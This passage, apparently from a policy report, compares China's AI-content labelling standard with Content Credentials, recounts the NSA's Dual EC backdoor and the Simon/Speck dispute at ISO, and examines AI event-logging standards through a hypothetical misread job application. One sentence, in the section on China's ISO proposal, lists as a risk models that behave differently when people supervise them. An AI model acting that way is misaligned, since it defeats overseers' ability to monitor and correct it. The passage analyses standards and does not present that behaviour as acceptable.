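Other clauses use ordinary safety tools to control users. If someone repeatedly enters illegal or unhealthy content, the company must take measures such as suspending the service, and it must announce this rule in advance. A model that runs on a phone must review its output with technology such as a keyword library, even offline, and keep safety logs. The software must be able to upload those logs when the phone reconnects or let someone export them from the device. The clause doesn't specify who receives the logs. Engineers could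 use them to fix faults, which would help the user, but the police could also use them to see what the user asked.

### Labels on AI-generated content

The labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, leaves companies less choice. Its prefix is GB rather than GB/T because it is mandatory. According to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which translates the text, mandatory standards have almost the authority of law. The standard took effect on 1 September 2025 together with the Labelling Measures, a regulation from the Cyberspace Administration of China and other departments.

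Each type of content has its own visible or audible label. Text needs a notice that AI generated it, or a superscript "AI", at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle. On an image, the notice goes at an edge or corner, in letters whose height is at least 5 per cent of the image's shortest side. In a video, the notice must appear in the opening frame and last at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short, long, short, short, which is "AI" in Morse code.

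A second label sits in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the content. It has seven fields:

- **Label** has the value 1 if AI generated the content, 2 if it may have done so and 3 if someone suspects that it did.
- **ContentProducer** names the AI service or gives its code.
- **ProduceID** is the unique number that the service gave the content.
- **ContentPropagator** names the platform that distributes it.
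- **PropagateID** is the platform's own number for it.
- **ReservedCode1** and **ReservedCode2** hold optional security information from the service and the platform.

None of the fields names the user. But if the service keeps a record of which account requested each item, anyone who can get that record can trace an image to the person who asked for it. That helps the victim of a fake nude find out who made it, but it could also help the authorities find the author of a satirical cartoon. The metadata standard has no rule on who may make this connection, so that depends on the company's records and the law on access to them.

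A file may keep only one copy of the hidden label, which has room for one platform, so the label can't show the whole route of a video that passes through three. The standard permits but doesn't require watermarks, which are signals hidden in the picture or sound itself. Metadata is easier to lose than a watermark because a screenshot doesn't copy it.

Platforms that distribute content must verify that files contain the hidden label, according to *China and Spain introduce AI generated content labelling requirements* by IPTC, a news industry body that develops metadata standards. Our Today's *China enforces new rules on labelling AI-generated content* (2025) adds that platforms must review content before release and attach a risk notice to content they suspect is AI-generated. App stores should check whether the apps they distribute follow the labelling rules, according to SESEC.

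This means platforms must detect synthetic content as well as label it. To decide whether to mark an unlabelled file as suspected synthetic content, a platform needs some way to tell synthetic content from real content, and detection software makes mistakes. If users upload a million genuine photographs a day and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, 10,000 real pictures a day will carry a warning that they may be fake. A journalist whose photograph of a flood carries that warning will find it harder to persuade people that the flood happened.

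### How Content Credentials differ

Outside China, the best-known alternative is Content Credentials, a specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The specification, which is now going through ISO's standardization process, covers camera photographs as well as AI-generated images. The software or device that makes a file attaches a digitally signed record of the file's origin. Editing software can add further signed records.

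| | GB 45438 | Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| How the content was made | Label gives one of three values for AI involvement | A history of creation and editing, which can record the use of AI |
| Who is identified | ContentProducer names the AI service | A certificate identifies the signer, often a company or device; naming a person is optional |
| How an item is identified | ProduceID, a number from the service | An identifier for the record, and a hash that ties it to the file |
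| Who passed it on | ContentPropagator and PropagateID, for one platform | Earlier records can stay attached; a platform need not add one |
| Protection against tampering | Two optional fields | Compulsory digital signature |
| Visible notice | Compulsory | Optional |
| Whether marking is optional | No, for services to the public in China | Yes, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Who verifies | Platforms must check | Anyone with suitable software can check |

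The hash in the table is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone changes the picture, the code no longer matches. The signature also shows which certificate holder signed the record, and software can compare the certificate with a list of trusted ones. Neither check proves that a picture is truthful, because a photographer can sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene.

A Chinese label is easier to forge, since anyone with a metadata editor can type a company's name into ContentProducer. The reserved fields could prevent this, and the standard gives an example that uses a hash as a signature. But each company chooses its own method, and the standard gives outsiders no common way to check the result. IPTC also points out that there is no globally recognised system for identifying pieces of content by number, so a ProduceID identifies content only within the service that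 issued it.

Photographers who have reason to stay anonymous can leave their names out of Content Credentials or attach no record at all, but so can someone who wants to deceive. If most honest pictures come to carry credentials, viewers can learn to distrust pictures without them, but until then they can infer almost nothing from a missing record. China's compulsory labelling deals with that problem for companies that obey the law, but does little about a person who runs a model at home and deletes the metadata.

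A file could carry both the Chinese label and Content Credentials, but the two can interfere with each other. On 28 August 2025, TC260 adopted a guide for writing the Chinese label into JPEG, PNG and four other types of image file. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI generated synthetic image content*, the guide uses XMP, a common metadata format. If a Chinese platform then writes its own name into a photograph that already has Content Credentials, the credentials' hash will usually stop matching, and software elsewhere will report that the file has changed. The platform could avoid this by adding a signed record of the change, but the Chinese standard doesn't require it to.

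Adoption of China's labels and Content Credentials is hard to compare. Chinese law has required companies to label AI-generated content and platforms to check for labels since September 2025, but this doesn't show how many files carry a label or keep it after users share them. Individual companies choose whether to adopt Content Credentials. Leica released a camera with them in 2023, and OpenAI began attaching them to generated images in 2024. IPTC reports that Meta, Apple, Pinterest and Google use its field for marking AI-generated images, which C2PA is also adopting. A company can use that field without cryptographically signing its files, so this isn't evidence that all four have adopted the full C2PA specification.

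### The guideline China took to ISO and the IEC

On 24 November 2026, the market regulator that counted 78 Chinese-led AI standards announced what it called the world's first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. Xinhua reported that China had developed it with "multiple countries" in response to risks such as deepfakes and the poisoning of models with bad data. The regulator gave no project number, but the proposal's Chinese title, as given in 新华网's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026), matches that of ISO/IEC TS 25568, a guide to addressing risks in generative AI systems.

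SC 42, the AI subcommittee, is developing the text in its working group on trustworthiness, which had an Irish convenor when the project began. The original proposal form, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), names SAC as the proposer and An Qing of Alibaba as the project leader. GB/T 45654, which Alibaba Cloud helped to write, also lists an An Qing among its main drafters, so the two texts probably share an author.

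SAC's form is dated 8 April 2024. National bodies voted between 29 October 2024 and 22 January 2025 on a later version, ISO's *New Work Item Proposal (NP)* (2024), which lists SC 42 itself as the proposer. The project began on 12 February 2025, according to DIN's *Information technology* entry, and its committee draft went out for comment on 8 May 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry. SAC had planned that step for August 2025 and publication for January 2027, a date the project will probably miss.

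The partner countries remain unnamed. According to 王 and 曹 (2026), in *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案*, the regulator said at the same press conference that experts from 16 countries were involved in a standard for AI in smart cities. It gave no number for the guideline, and SAC's form lists no co-sponsor. Every new ISO or IEC project needs experts from several national bodies, so "developed with multiple countries" would be true of almost any project in SC 42 and doesn't show that any other government endorses the text.

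The regulator's claim that the proposal was the first is plausible if it means the first proposal for risk guidance at ISO and the IEC. In 2024, Chinese and American companies including Ant Group, Baidu, OpenAI and Nvidia had already published two documents on generative AI and large language models outside those bodies. Feng described them as international standards in *China's Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia*. SC 42 was already adding generative AI to its vocabulary standard when SAC made its proposal, and the proposal form mentions that work. The text will be a Technical Specification, which ranks below a full International Standard, and it will give guidance rather than set pass marks.

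The guideline's scope covers the objectives a company should consider when it looks for risks, where those risks come from, who faces them and how to treat them. ISO's 2024 outline of the guideline includes dangers that GB/T 45654 doesn't name among its 31 risks, such as models that help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or that behave differently when people supervise them. The outline would be familiar to AI safety researchers in Britain or the United States.

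It does not mention core socialist values, subversion or separatism, and it has no keyword library or refusal quota. The 16 related documents on SAC's form are all from ISO and the IEC. Two phrases resemble Chinese rules. The first, that generated content should "align with mainstream social values and objective laws", is similar to the provision in GB/T 45654 that answers should fit "mainstream perception". The second, that content likely to cause confusion should be marked and traceable, resembles GB 45438, which typically applies to services that could confuse or mislead the public.

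Most countries could accept the phrase about marking. "Mainstream social values" is more troublesome, because the outline doesn't specify whose mainstream. A company in Beijing could cite it when its chatbot refuses to discuss Taiwanese independence, and a company in a country that punishes homosexuality could cite it when a chatbot refuses to advise a gay teenager. Another clause weighs against such refusals by calling for content that reflects the various preferences in society. The outline is almost two years older than the committee draft, and the working group may have removed the phrase since. If it hasn't, national bodies can still ask for its removal.

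The outline also makes a choice about responsibility that has little to do with censorship. It assigns the management of malicious users to the companies that provide platforms, services or products, arguing that a model's developer can't easily do it. Its table of responsibilities lists providers and regulators under malicious use, but not developers of foundation models. This favours a company that trains a model and lets others build on it. Alibaba does that, but it also sells cloud services, so the clause could add to its duties. A victim of AI-written malware might reasonably think the developer should share the responsibility.

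China doesn't plan to adopt the guideline unchanged. In December 2025, SESEC observed a meeting at which Alibaba Cloud experts, who also contribute to the international text, proposed a Chinese standard on the same subject. They intended to keep the international framework but said its technical specifications were unlikely to work in China without changes. These changes would be too large for the Chinese text to count as an adoption, even a modified one. So if content rules like those in GB/T 45654 are added to the framework, this is more likely to happen in the Chinese version than at ISO. Most of the Chinese experts at the meeting supported the plan, and many wanted to publish the Chinese version before the international one.

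## The US National Security Agency's ciphers at ISO

Researchers seldom learn who wanted a clause in a Chinese submission or why. They know much more about the US National Security Agency (NSA) from leaked files, published emails and committee members' later accounts. The NSA both spies on foreign communications and protects American government systems, so it has reasons to want some codes strong and others weak.

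The agency has twice brought its own cryptography to SC 27, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on information security. The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG became an international standard in 2005 and almost certainly contained a back door. SC 27 rejected the ciphers Simon and Speck in 2018, although nobody had broken them.

### How the constants could hide a key

Encryption needs keys that nobody can guess. Computers collect a little physical randomness and expand it with a pseudorandom number generator, which keeps a secret internal number called its state. At each step, the generator uses the state to compute an output and then a new state. Some outputs become secret keys, while others cross the network openly when a connection starts. An eavesdropper who can work out the next state from an open output can compute the keys that follow.

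Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) uses two fixed constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but there is no known practical way to recover the number from the result. If the state is s, the output comes from s × Q and the next state from s × P.

Whoever chooses the constants can make P equal d × Q, where d is a secret number. In ordinary arithmetic, for example, if Q is 7 and d is 3, then P is 21. A state of 4 gives an output of 4 × 7, or 28, and a next state of 4 × 21, or 84. An eavesdropper who sees 28 and knows d can multiply 28 by 3 to get the next state. With ordinary numbers anyone could find d by dividing 21 by 7, but on the curve only the person who chose the constants is likely to know it. The real generator also drops 16 bits of each output, so the eavesdropper has to try at most 65,536 possibilities.

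The attack works in practice. The original d has never become public, so Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen and other researchers tested the attack by putting their own constants into commercial software (*Dual EC*, 2015). With 16 processors, they broke a connection made by one of RSA Security's products in under three seconds. Some other products took an hour or more.

### Three standards bodies

In 2003, SC 27 was well into developing a standard for random number generators that did not include Dual EC. Nineteen of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and submitted a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC with the NSA's constants. ISO published a standard containing the algorithm in 2005.

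The NSA had also taken Dual EC to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States at ISO. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, call this a clever route. ANSI membership costs too much for most universities, and only national bodies can join ISO, so few academic cryptographers examined the text early on. Dual EC then went to NIST, the American standards agency, whose cryptographic standards are adopted by companies around the world.

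Ashur and Luykx, in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, date ISO's approval of the algorithm to November 2005, seven months before NIST's. ISO therefore helped the algorithm become a standard, rather than simply copying one that NIST had already checked. Scientific American reported the opposite order in 2013.

In October 2004, NIST's John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public half of a key pair, so somebody could hold the private half. A different way of generating Q would have avoided this, but Johnson wrote that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and did not allow public discussion of it. Kelsey later admitted missing the significance. According to Kostyuk and Landau, NIST asked whether anyone had corrupted the algorithm and found no evidence of it, but it should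 have asked whether anyone could have corrupted it.

NIST allowed users to generate their own constants, but a product could get federal certification only with the NSA's. NIST's *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* reports that, as far as NIST knew, nobody used their own. As with the optional fields in Chinese police standards, the rules for buyers mattered more than the choice the standard allowed.

### The warnings and the leak

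Academic papers in 2006 showed that Dual EC's outputs were not random enough. The algorithm was also thousands of times slower than its competitors. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained at a cryptography conference how its constants could conceal a back door. They did not accuse the NSA of building one. NIST kept the algorithm, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers needed to use the back door. Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use the algorithm.

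In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated that the NSA had written the standard and privately called its adoption "a challenge in finesse". In budget papers, the agency sought money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Cryptographers had shown in 2007 that Dual EC could contain a back door, and the documents were evidence that the NSA had intended one. Dual EC was also in dozens of commercial software libraries and was the default in RSA Security's. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default.

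The NSA has not confirmed that it held the key. Richard George, a senior official there until 2011, said in 2014 that the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use and had expected nobody else to choose something so slow and ugly. The payment to RSA makes that hard to believe. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's research director, called the agency's failure to drop its support for Dual EC "regrettable", according to Threatpost's *NSA Official*. He said the cost to the Defense Department of changing algorithms had not been a good enough reason to continue. He was apologizing for the agency's defense of Dual EC after the warnings, not for its decision to propose the algorithm.

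NIST advised against using the algorithm within days of the 2013 reports. In 2014 it announced that it was removing the algorithm from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). It published the final revision in 2015. ISO also withdrew its endorsement. By then, someone other than the NSA had probably used the back door. Kostyuk and Landau cite a Bloomberg report that hackers linked to the Chinese government changed the constants in Juniper's network equipment in 2012. Anyone who knew the new d could then read traffic that customers believed was private.

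### Simon and Speck

The United States proposed Simon and Speck to SC 27 in autumn 2014. Both are families of block ciphers, which use a shared secret key to encrypt data in blocks of a fixed size. The NSA designed them for devices with very little power or memory, such as radio tags, and published them in 2013 for anyone to use for free. It hoped an ISO standard would encourage companies to build them into equipment the US government could buy. Even so, the NSA's *Algorithms to Support the Evolution of Information Assurance Needs* recommends the established cipher AES for any device that can run it.

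Each cipher repeats a simple scrambling step, called a round, dozens of times. Extra rounds make it safer but slower. Designers normally publish a rationale that explains how they chose the number of rounds and which attacks they tried. Kondo, Sasaki and Iwata pointed out in *On the Design Rationale of SIMON Block Cipher* (2016) that the NSA had not done this.

Ashur and Luykx served on the committee as experts. They are sharply critical of the NSA and reconstruct one discussion from memory, but much of their account rests on ballots and written replies. In the first consultation, Russia and the United States supported the NSA's ciphers, Simon and Speck, while Germany and Norway opposed them. Two of the NSA's designers became the project's editors, so they handled objections to their own work. The next consultation dropped the question of whether the standard should include the ciphers. When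 experts questioned the ciphers' security in 2016, the editors answered that the decision to start the project "has already been made".

Many of the doubts came from American allies. *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017), a Reuters report based on interviews and emails, found that more than a dozen experts feared the NSA knew how to break the ciphers. Christian Wenzel-Benner, a German delegate, wrote that all seven German experts were "very concerned" and asked why anyone should trust a source that had recently compromised ISO standards. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate and computer science professor, said, "I don't trust the designers." Japan also opposed the proposal.

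Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken the algorithms, though he agreed that trust in American government participants was gone. Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA's defensive division, told Menn that there were legitimate questions about whether anyone needed them.

National bodies voted three times at the committee stage, where two-thirds support can count as consensus if there is doubt.

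| Ballot | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Mid-2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

In the first ballot, 26 national bodies abstained, more than voted either way. Ashur and Luykx say that many lack the expertise to judge such proposals, so they abstain or approve by default. After that ballot, the editors dropped every version with blocks smaller than 128 bits and promised a design rationale.

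The NSA's design rationale, *Notes on the design and analysis of SIMON and SPECK* (Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues, 2017), made matters worse. It put the security margin, the share of rounds that known attacks do not reach, at more than 25 per cent for every version. Experts who combined the paper's figures got less than 20 per cent for all versions of Speck and as little as 12.5 per cent for one version of Simon. The NSA replied that the experts had misread a deliberately cautious estimate, which it halved in a revision. The paper also relied on other people's published analysis where readers had expected the NSA's own.

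At a meeting in Berlin in late 2017, experts asked the editors whether the NSA had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer either question. Although the second ballot had just reached a two-thirds majority, the committee concluded that substantial opposition remained and ordered a third ballot.

After the third ballot fell short, the working group met in Wuhan in April 2018, where eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to hold another ballot and four abstained. SC 27 confirmed the cancellation. The group said it had decided to cancel because the designers had refused to disclose more and the dispute was harming other work. It added that its decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' security.

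The NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* quotes that last point in the agency's defence. It also states that the NSA knows of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers, cites more than 70 outside analyses and notes that a majority supported the ciphers in every ballot. All this may be true. The paper says the ciphers needed 75 per cent support, probably because no more than a quarter of votes can be negative in the enquiry vote, the next stage. About a third of votes were negative in each committee ballot, so the ciphers would have had difficulty passing the enquiry vote too.

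### Acceptance in another committee

Seven months after the Wuhan vote, ISO and the IEC published standards for using Simon and Speck in radio tags. The standards came from SC 31, the subcommittee for automatic identification, which covers tags and barcodes. Both subcommittees had been considering the NSA's ciphers at the same time, so the SC 31 standards were not simply a second attempt after a defeat. The NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* argues that tags need encryption to prevent impersonation but have little circuitry or power to spare for it.

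That is a better case than the general one made to SC 27, because it concerns a particular device with a known constraint. SC 31 may also have had fewer cryptographers to question the design, though no public account describes its discussions. ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024 after a review, so a company can advertise a tag that uses Simon as conforming to an international standard, despite SC 27's refusal.

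### Why SC 27 refused

Voting by national bodies allowed seven or eight countries to hold up a proposal from the United States in the 2018 case, so no single ally had to do so alone. But it does not explain the difference between 2005 and 2018, because SC 27 voted in both cases.

Those countries had experts who could analyze the design. Dunkelman, Ashur and Luykx were all academic cryptographers, and ISO's membership rules let academics take part once national bodies chose to send them. They could draw on dozens of outside papers, since the NSA had published the ciphers in full before proposing them. When SC 27 considered Dual EC, nobody had yet publicly explained how its constants could hide a key.

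The demand for a rationale meant that opponents could object to the ciphers without breaking them. They could ask how the designers had chosen the number of rounds and vote no if the answer was poor. Kelsey had asked an equally good question about Q in 2004, but the algorithm became a standard despite a refusal to discuss it. By 2017 the committee knew that such a refusal could conceal a backdoor.

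Two cases are too few to tell how much each of these conditions contributed. If Simon and Speck are as sound as the NSA says, SC 27 denied the makers of small devices a useful option because it distrusted the agency over something the agency had done a decade earlier.

### What carries over to AI standards

A committee can demand reasons for an AI requirement just as it can for a cipher. If a draft requires a camera log to include ethnic group, delegates can ask who needs the field, which alternatives the drafters considered and why they rejected them. They can also avoid NIST's mistake by asking what a buyer could do with the field, whatever the proposer intends. Critics of the ITU's discontinued face recognition item asked roughly that question.

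NIST's later reforms would also be easy to apply to AI standards. It now accepts submissions to proposed standards only in writing and names any agency that helps to design one, even when it cannot name the staff involved. NIST also more than tripled its staff of cryptographers, from four. An AI committee would need a wider mix of people, including some who know policing or discrimination law, because software engineers alone may not see how an official could misuse a log.

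Voting by many countries offers less protection against an ethnicity field than against a secret back door. A back door benefits whoever holds the key and endangers everyone else, so even close allies of the United States had reason to object. An ethnicity field gives the same power to every police force that buys the system. Some governments will want that power, and the minorities it threatens have no vote of their own.

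The kind of proof available for Dual EC can settle only some disputes about AI standards. Anyone can demonstrate the back door by choosing new constants for Dual EC, and the demonstration works the same way in every country. It persuades people because they already agree that strangers should not be able to predict a key. If an AI standard specifies a method for signing logs or labels, cryptographers can look for a hidden flaw in the same way. Testers can also measure how often a camera misidentifies people, or show that a supposedly anonymous log reveals someone's journeys. But an ethnicity field has no hidden flaw to find, and two experts can agree on everything it does and still disagree about whether a standard should require it.

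Simon and Speck are the closer precedent for such disputes, because SC 27 rejected them although no one had proved they were flawed. But their opponents shared the NSA's stated aim of a secure cipher and could argue about a technical matter, the number of rounds. If ISO's rule on technical comments pushes opponents of an ethnicity field to criticise its error rate, the sponsor can respond by building a more accurate classifier.

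## The international standard for AI event logs

EU lawmakers decided that high-risk AI systems must record events while they run. Unlike with face recognition and the NSA's ciphers, no company or agency had to persuade a committee that event logs needed a standard. The lawmakers left standards committees to decide which events matter and what each log entry should contain. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 and a European companion, EN 18229-1, cover most of these details.

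### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. These systems include software for hiring, credit scoring and identifying people by their faces. The Act doesn't list the events, but they must be relevant to at least one of three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) monitor it after sale, or helping the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor it in use.

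It is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people by their faces or other physical features, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from a German engineering association that sells advice on the law, sets out the four things these systems must at least be able to record:

- the start and end of each period of use
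- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

The third item supplies some of the information that was missing in the station example. The Act's minimum logging requirement covers only matches, so a log that meets only that minimum has no record of listed people whom the system misses.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act sets no maximum retention period.

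Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the incident and the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and the Act also sets maximum time limits for reporting.

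| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement that harms people across several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These periods run from the moment the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A company that logs little will become aware of less, so the reporting duty depends heavily on the logging duty. (The Act has separate reporting rules for the most capable general-purpose models.)

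### From a log format to a framework

The idea of a logging standard predates the final Act. BSI's *AI system logging* reproduces an early proposal, based on the November 2022 draft, for a document that would define log formats precisely, including machine-readable schemas. The proposer suggested publishing them with an open-source library so that small companies could automate part of their compliance.

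The proposer had consulted AI auditors and an organisation that hoped to certify AI systems, and also raised the idea with European Commission observers at a meeting of JTC 21, the European AI committee. Asked whether regulators might need logs in real time, the observers thought this might be unnecessary, depending on the situation, and described something closer to a "blackbox" approach, in which someone retrieves the data when needed. The difference is large for anyone whose data is in the log, because a live feed would let an authority watch everybody, while an authority would normally have reason to check a black box only after something had gone wrong.

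JTC 21 members favoured splitting the work into two parts, on record keeping and conformity assessment, but the project that followed was structured differently. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international AI subcommittee, registered ISO/IEC 24970 as a new project on 15 March 2024, according to Genorma's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. In October 2024, the subcommittee revised the scope so that the standard would give "requirements and guidance on a supporting information model". An information model sets out what kinds of entry a log has and what each contains. By the November 2025 draft, the model had moved to an informative annex, so a product can conform without using it.

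National bodies voted on that draft until February 2026. Smith (2026), the standard's project editor, reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that the text had just reached final draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* both still list it as a final draft, though neither entry is dated. The committee could have changed the November text before it reached that stage.

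### What ISO/IEC 24970 contains

iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* shows part of the November draft, in which a log can include inputs, outputs, decisions, error messages, snapshots of the system's state and notes that people add by hand. A typical entry has a time, a source, an event type code, the content and a severity level. The draft uses "can" for most of this, which in ISO's drafting language describes a possibility rather than a requirement.

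The contents list in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) gives the events that can trigger an entry.

| Origin | Triggers |
|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes, transmission of user information |
| Automated monitoring | Inputs designed to fool the model, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, model drift, model development for audit purposes |
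| Human oversight | Interventions by users or operators |

Drift means that a model's performance changes over time, often because the world no longer resembles its training data.

The core requirement, in clause 6.1, is that an organisation must consider risk when it decides which events to detect, which of those are relevant and which of the relevant ones to log. The technical documentation must "explain and justify" the criteria for relevance and for logging, along with any limits due to privacy, memory or processing power.

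The free preview stops partway through clause 6.2, on traceability. The rest is behind a paywall, including clauses 7 (triggers), 8 (required and recommended information) and 9 (storage and access), and the annex with the information model. DIN Media's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the draft from 105.20 euros. VDE's summary of the paid clauses mentions error codes, error recovery steps, timestamps, component identifiers and user IDs "where privacy permits".

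### The European companion

Under the Vienna Agreement, which ISO and the European body CEN have used since 1991, ISO takes the lead on subjects of common interest and CEN adopts or builds on the result. Smith describes the logging standards as the clearest example of this in the AI Act programme. ISO/IEC 24970 covers the general technical content. EN 18229-1 connects it to the Act and has an annex that matches the European standard's clauses to the legal requirements. Once the Commission has cited EN 18229-1, a company that wants a presumption of conformity will need to follow it, including the parts of the ISO standard that it makes compulsory by reference. National bodies from outside Europe, including those of China and the United States, therefore have a vote on technical details that support an EU law.

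The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, fifteen months late. It is part of a programme that CEN-CENELEC promised to speed up in its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The Serbian standards institute (ISS, 2026) gave 27 July as the closing date for comments.

iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* shows how the draft fills some of the Act's gaps. Article 12 calls for a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" without specifying who judges that. Clause 5.2.2 gives the job to the provider. A table then adds requirements according to the kind of harm that could occur. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. That could be much longer than six months.

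The draft also defines traceability under Article 12. The logs must support an account of the system's functioning that lets "a competent authority or provider" verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition leaves out the deployer and the person the system made a decision about, and it doesn't cover whether the system treated that person correctly.

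Most of the detail is again in the paid text, which costs from 90.50 euros according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The preview ends at the first row of the traceability table in clause 5.2, so it omits the clauses on identifying events (5.3), storage and privacy (5.4), the events themselves (5.5), biometric systems (5.6) and documentation (6). Clause 5.5 contains a table that DIN (2026) lists as "Summary of events to log". If that table sets firm requirements, it could considerably limit the provider's discretion.

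### A job application that software misread

An imaginary employer buys software to screen 2,000 applications for a warehouse manager's job. One applicant has run a warehouse since 2017 and gives the dates as "2017 –". The software records the job as beginning and ending in 2017, counts one year's experience, and gives the applicant a score of 41. The cut-off is 60, and the recruiter sees only the people above it. The applicant gets a rejection on 3 March, hears in October that the employer interviewed people with two years' experience, and complains.

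The misread date did not cause a crash. ISO/IEC 24970 defines a software error as an "erroneous result produced by the use of software product", which would cover the misread date, but an error can trigger a log entry only if some part of the system detects it. So whether any record of the mistake exists depends on how the provider has interpreted the rest of the standard.

A provider that reads it narrowly might decide that the risks worth logging are breakdowns, attacks and bias against whole groups. A provider that reads it broadly might start from the European draft's definition of harm, which includes economic interference with a person's fundamental rights, whether or not the person is aware of it. That provider would then expect individual mistakes and log individual decisions.

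| What happened | Minimal log | Generous log |
|---|---|---|
| The employer set the cut-off at 60 | No entry | Time, old and new values, staff ID |
| The software read the CV | One entry for the batch of 2,000 | Link to the CV, and the dates and skills extracted from it |
| The software gave a score of 41 | Software version only | Score, main factors, software version |
| The software left the applicant off the list | Number of names returned | Individual result, linked to the score and cut-off |
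| The recruiter never opened the application | No entry | Entry showing that no review took place |

The European draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so a provider could reasonably treat the missing human review in the last row as an event.

With the minimal log, the employer can confirm little more than that the software ran on 3 March. The applicant learns nothing useful. The provider and the regulator can reconstruct the decision only by running the same CV through the same version of the software, which would probably reveal the misread date in minutes. This works only if somebody has kept both the CV and that version, but employers often delete unsuccessful applications after a few months to comply with data protection law.

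With the more detailed log, the provider can find the fault without the original CV. It can also search for every applicant whose latest job apparently ended in the year it began. If 100 of the 2,000 applicants wrote their dates the same way, the search will find them all. The employer can follow the record too, if the software displays it in a readable form. A regulator can obtain the logs by sending the provider a reasoned request, but it first needs some reason to suspect a problem.

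The applicant is the person best placed to spot the mistake and needs to see only one line of the log, "Experience: 1 year". The Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in such a decision, and data protection law gives them access to their own data. But the access clauses in ISO/IEC 24970 have headings for third parties, AI users and AI providers, and "AI user" means whoever uses the product, in this case the employer. VDE reports that third parties can have access only if they hold the necessary permissions and can guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and later deletion. Those conditions are reasonable for an auditing firm but make little sense for an applicant who wants to read one line about their own career. A clause requiring the system to produce an extract for each affected person would have helped this applicant more than giving a regulator access to thousands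 of entries.

A six-month retention period that starts on 3 March ends on 3 September, so both logs may be gone by October. The European draft requires longer retention if the lost job counts as irreversible harm, but the provider makes that assessment when it designs the system.

Even the minimal log could satisfy the draft's definition of traceability. The software already misread dates this way when it went on sale, so on 3 March it was running as marketed and for its intended purpose. A regulator could verify both from the log without learning why the employer rejected this applicant.

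The provider probably wouldn't have to report the misread date as a serious incident. That would change if people from one country tended to write dates that way, because the software might then be discriminating unlawfully on grounds of ethnic origin. The provider would have at most 15 days to report it, or two days if the infringement had harmed people across several member states. With the minimal log, though, the provider might never find the pattern, and the reporting period would not begin.

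### Who pays for a fuller log

The fuller log can also harm applicants, because it holds searchable details about all 2,000 of them. CVs often reveal nationality, trade union work or a career gap due to illness, and once the software has turned these into fields, a curious manager can sort applicants by them. A leak would expose everyone, although the log is kept to help only the few whose CVs the software misread.

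The log also records what the recruiter does. If it shows that the recruiter opened each application for four seconds, an applicant has good evidence that human review was a formality. The employer can use the same figure to rank its recruiters by speed and push the slower ones to go faster, which would make the reviews worse. The problem is sharper under the biometric rules, which require the system to be able to identify the people who verified each match. This discourages officers from approving matches carelessly, but also creates a personal file on them. One compromise is to log a staff code and keep the list of names elsewhere, for use only when somebody complains.

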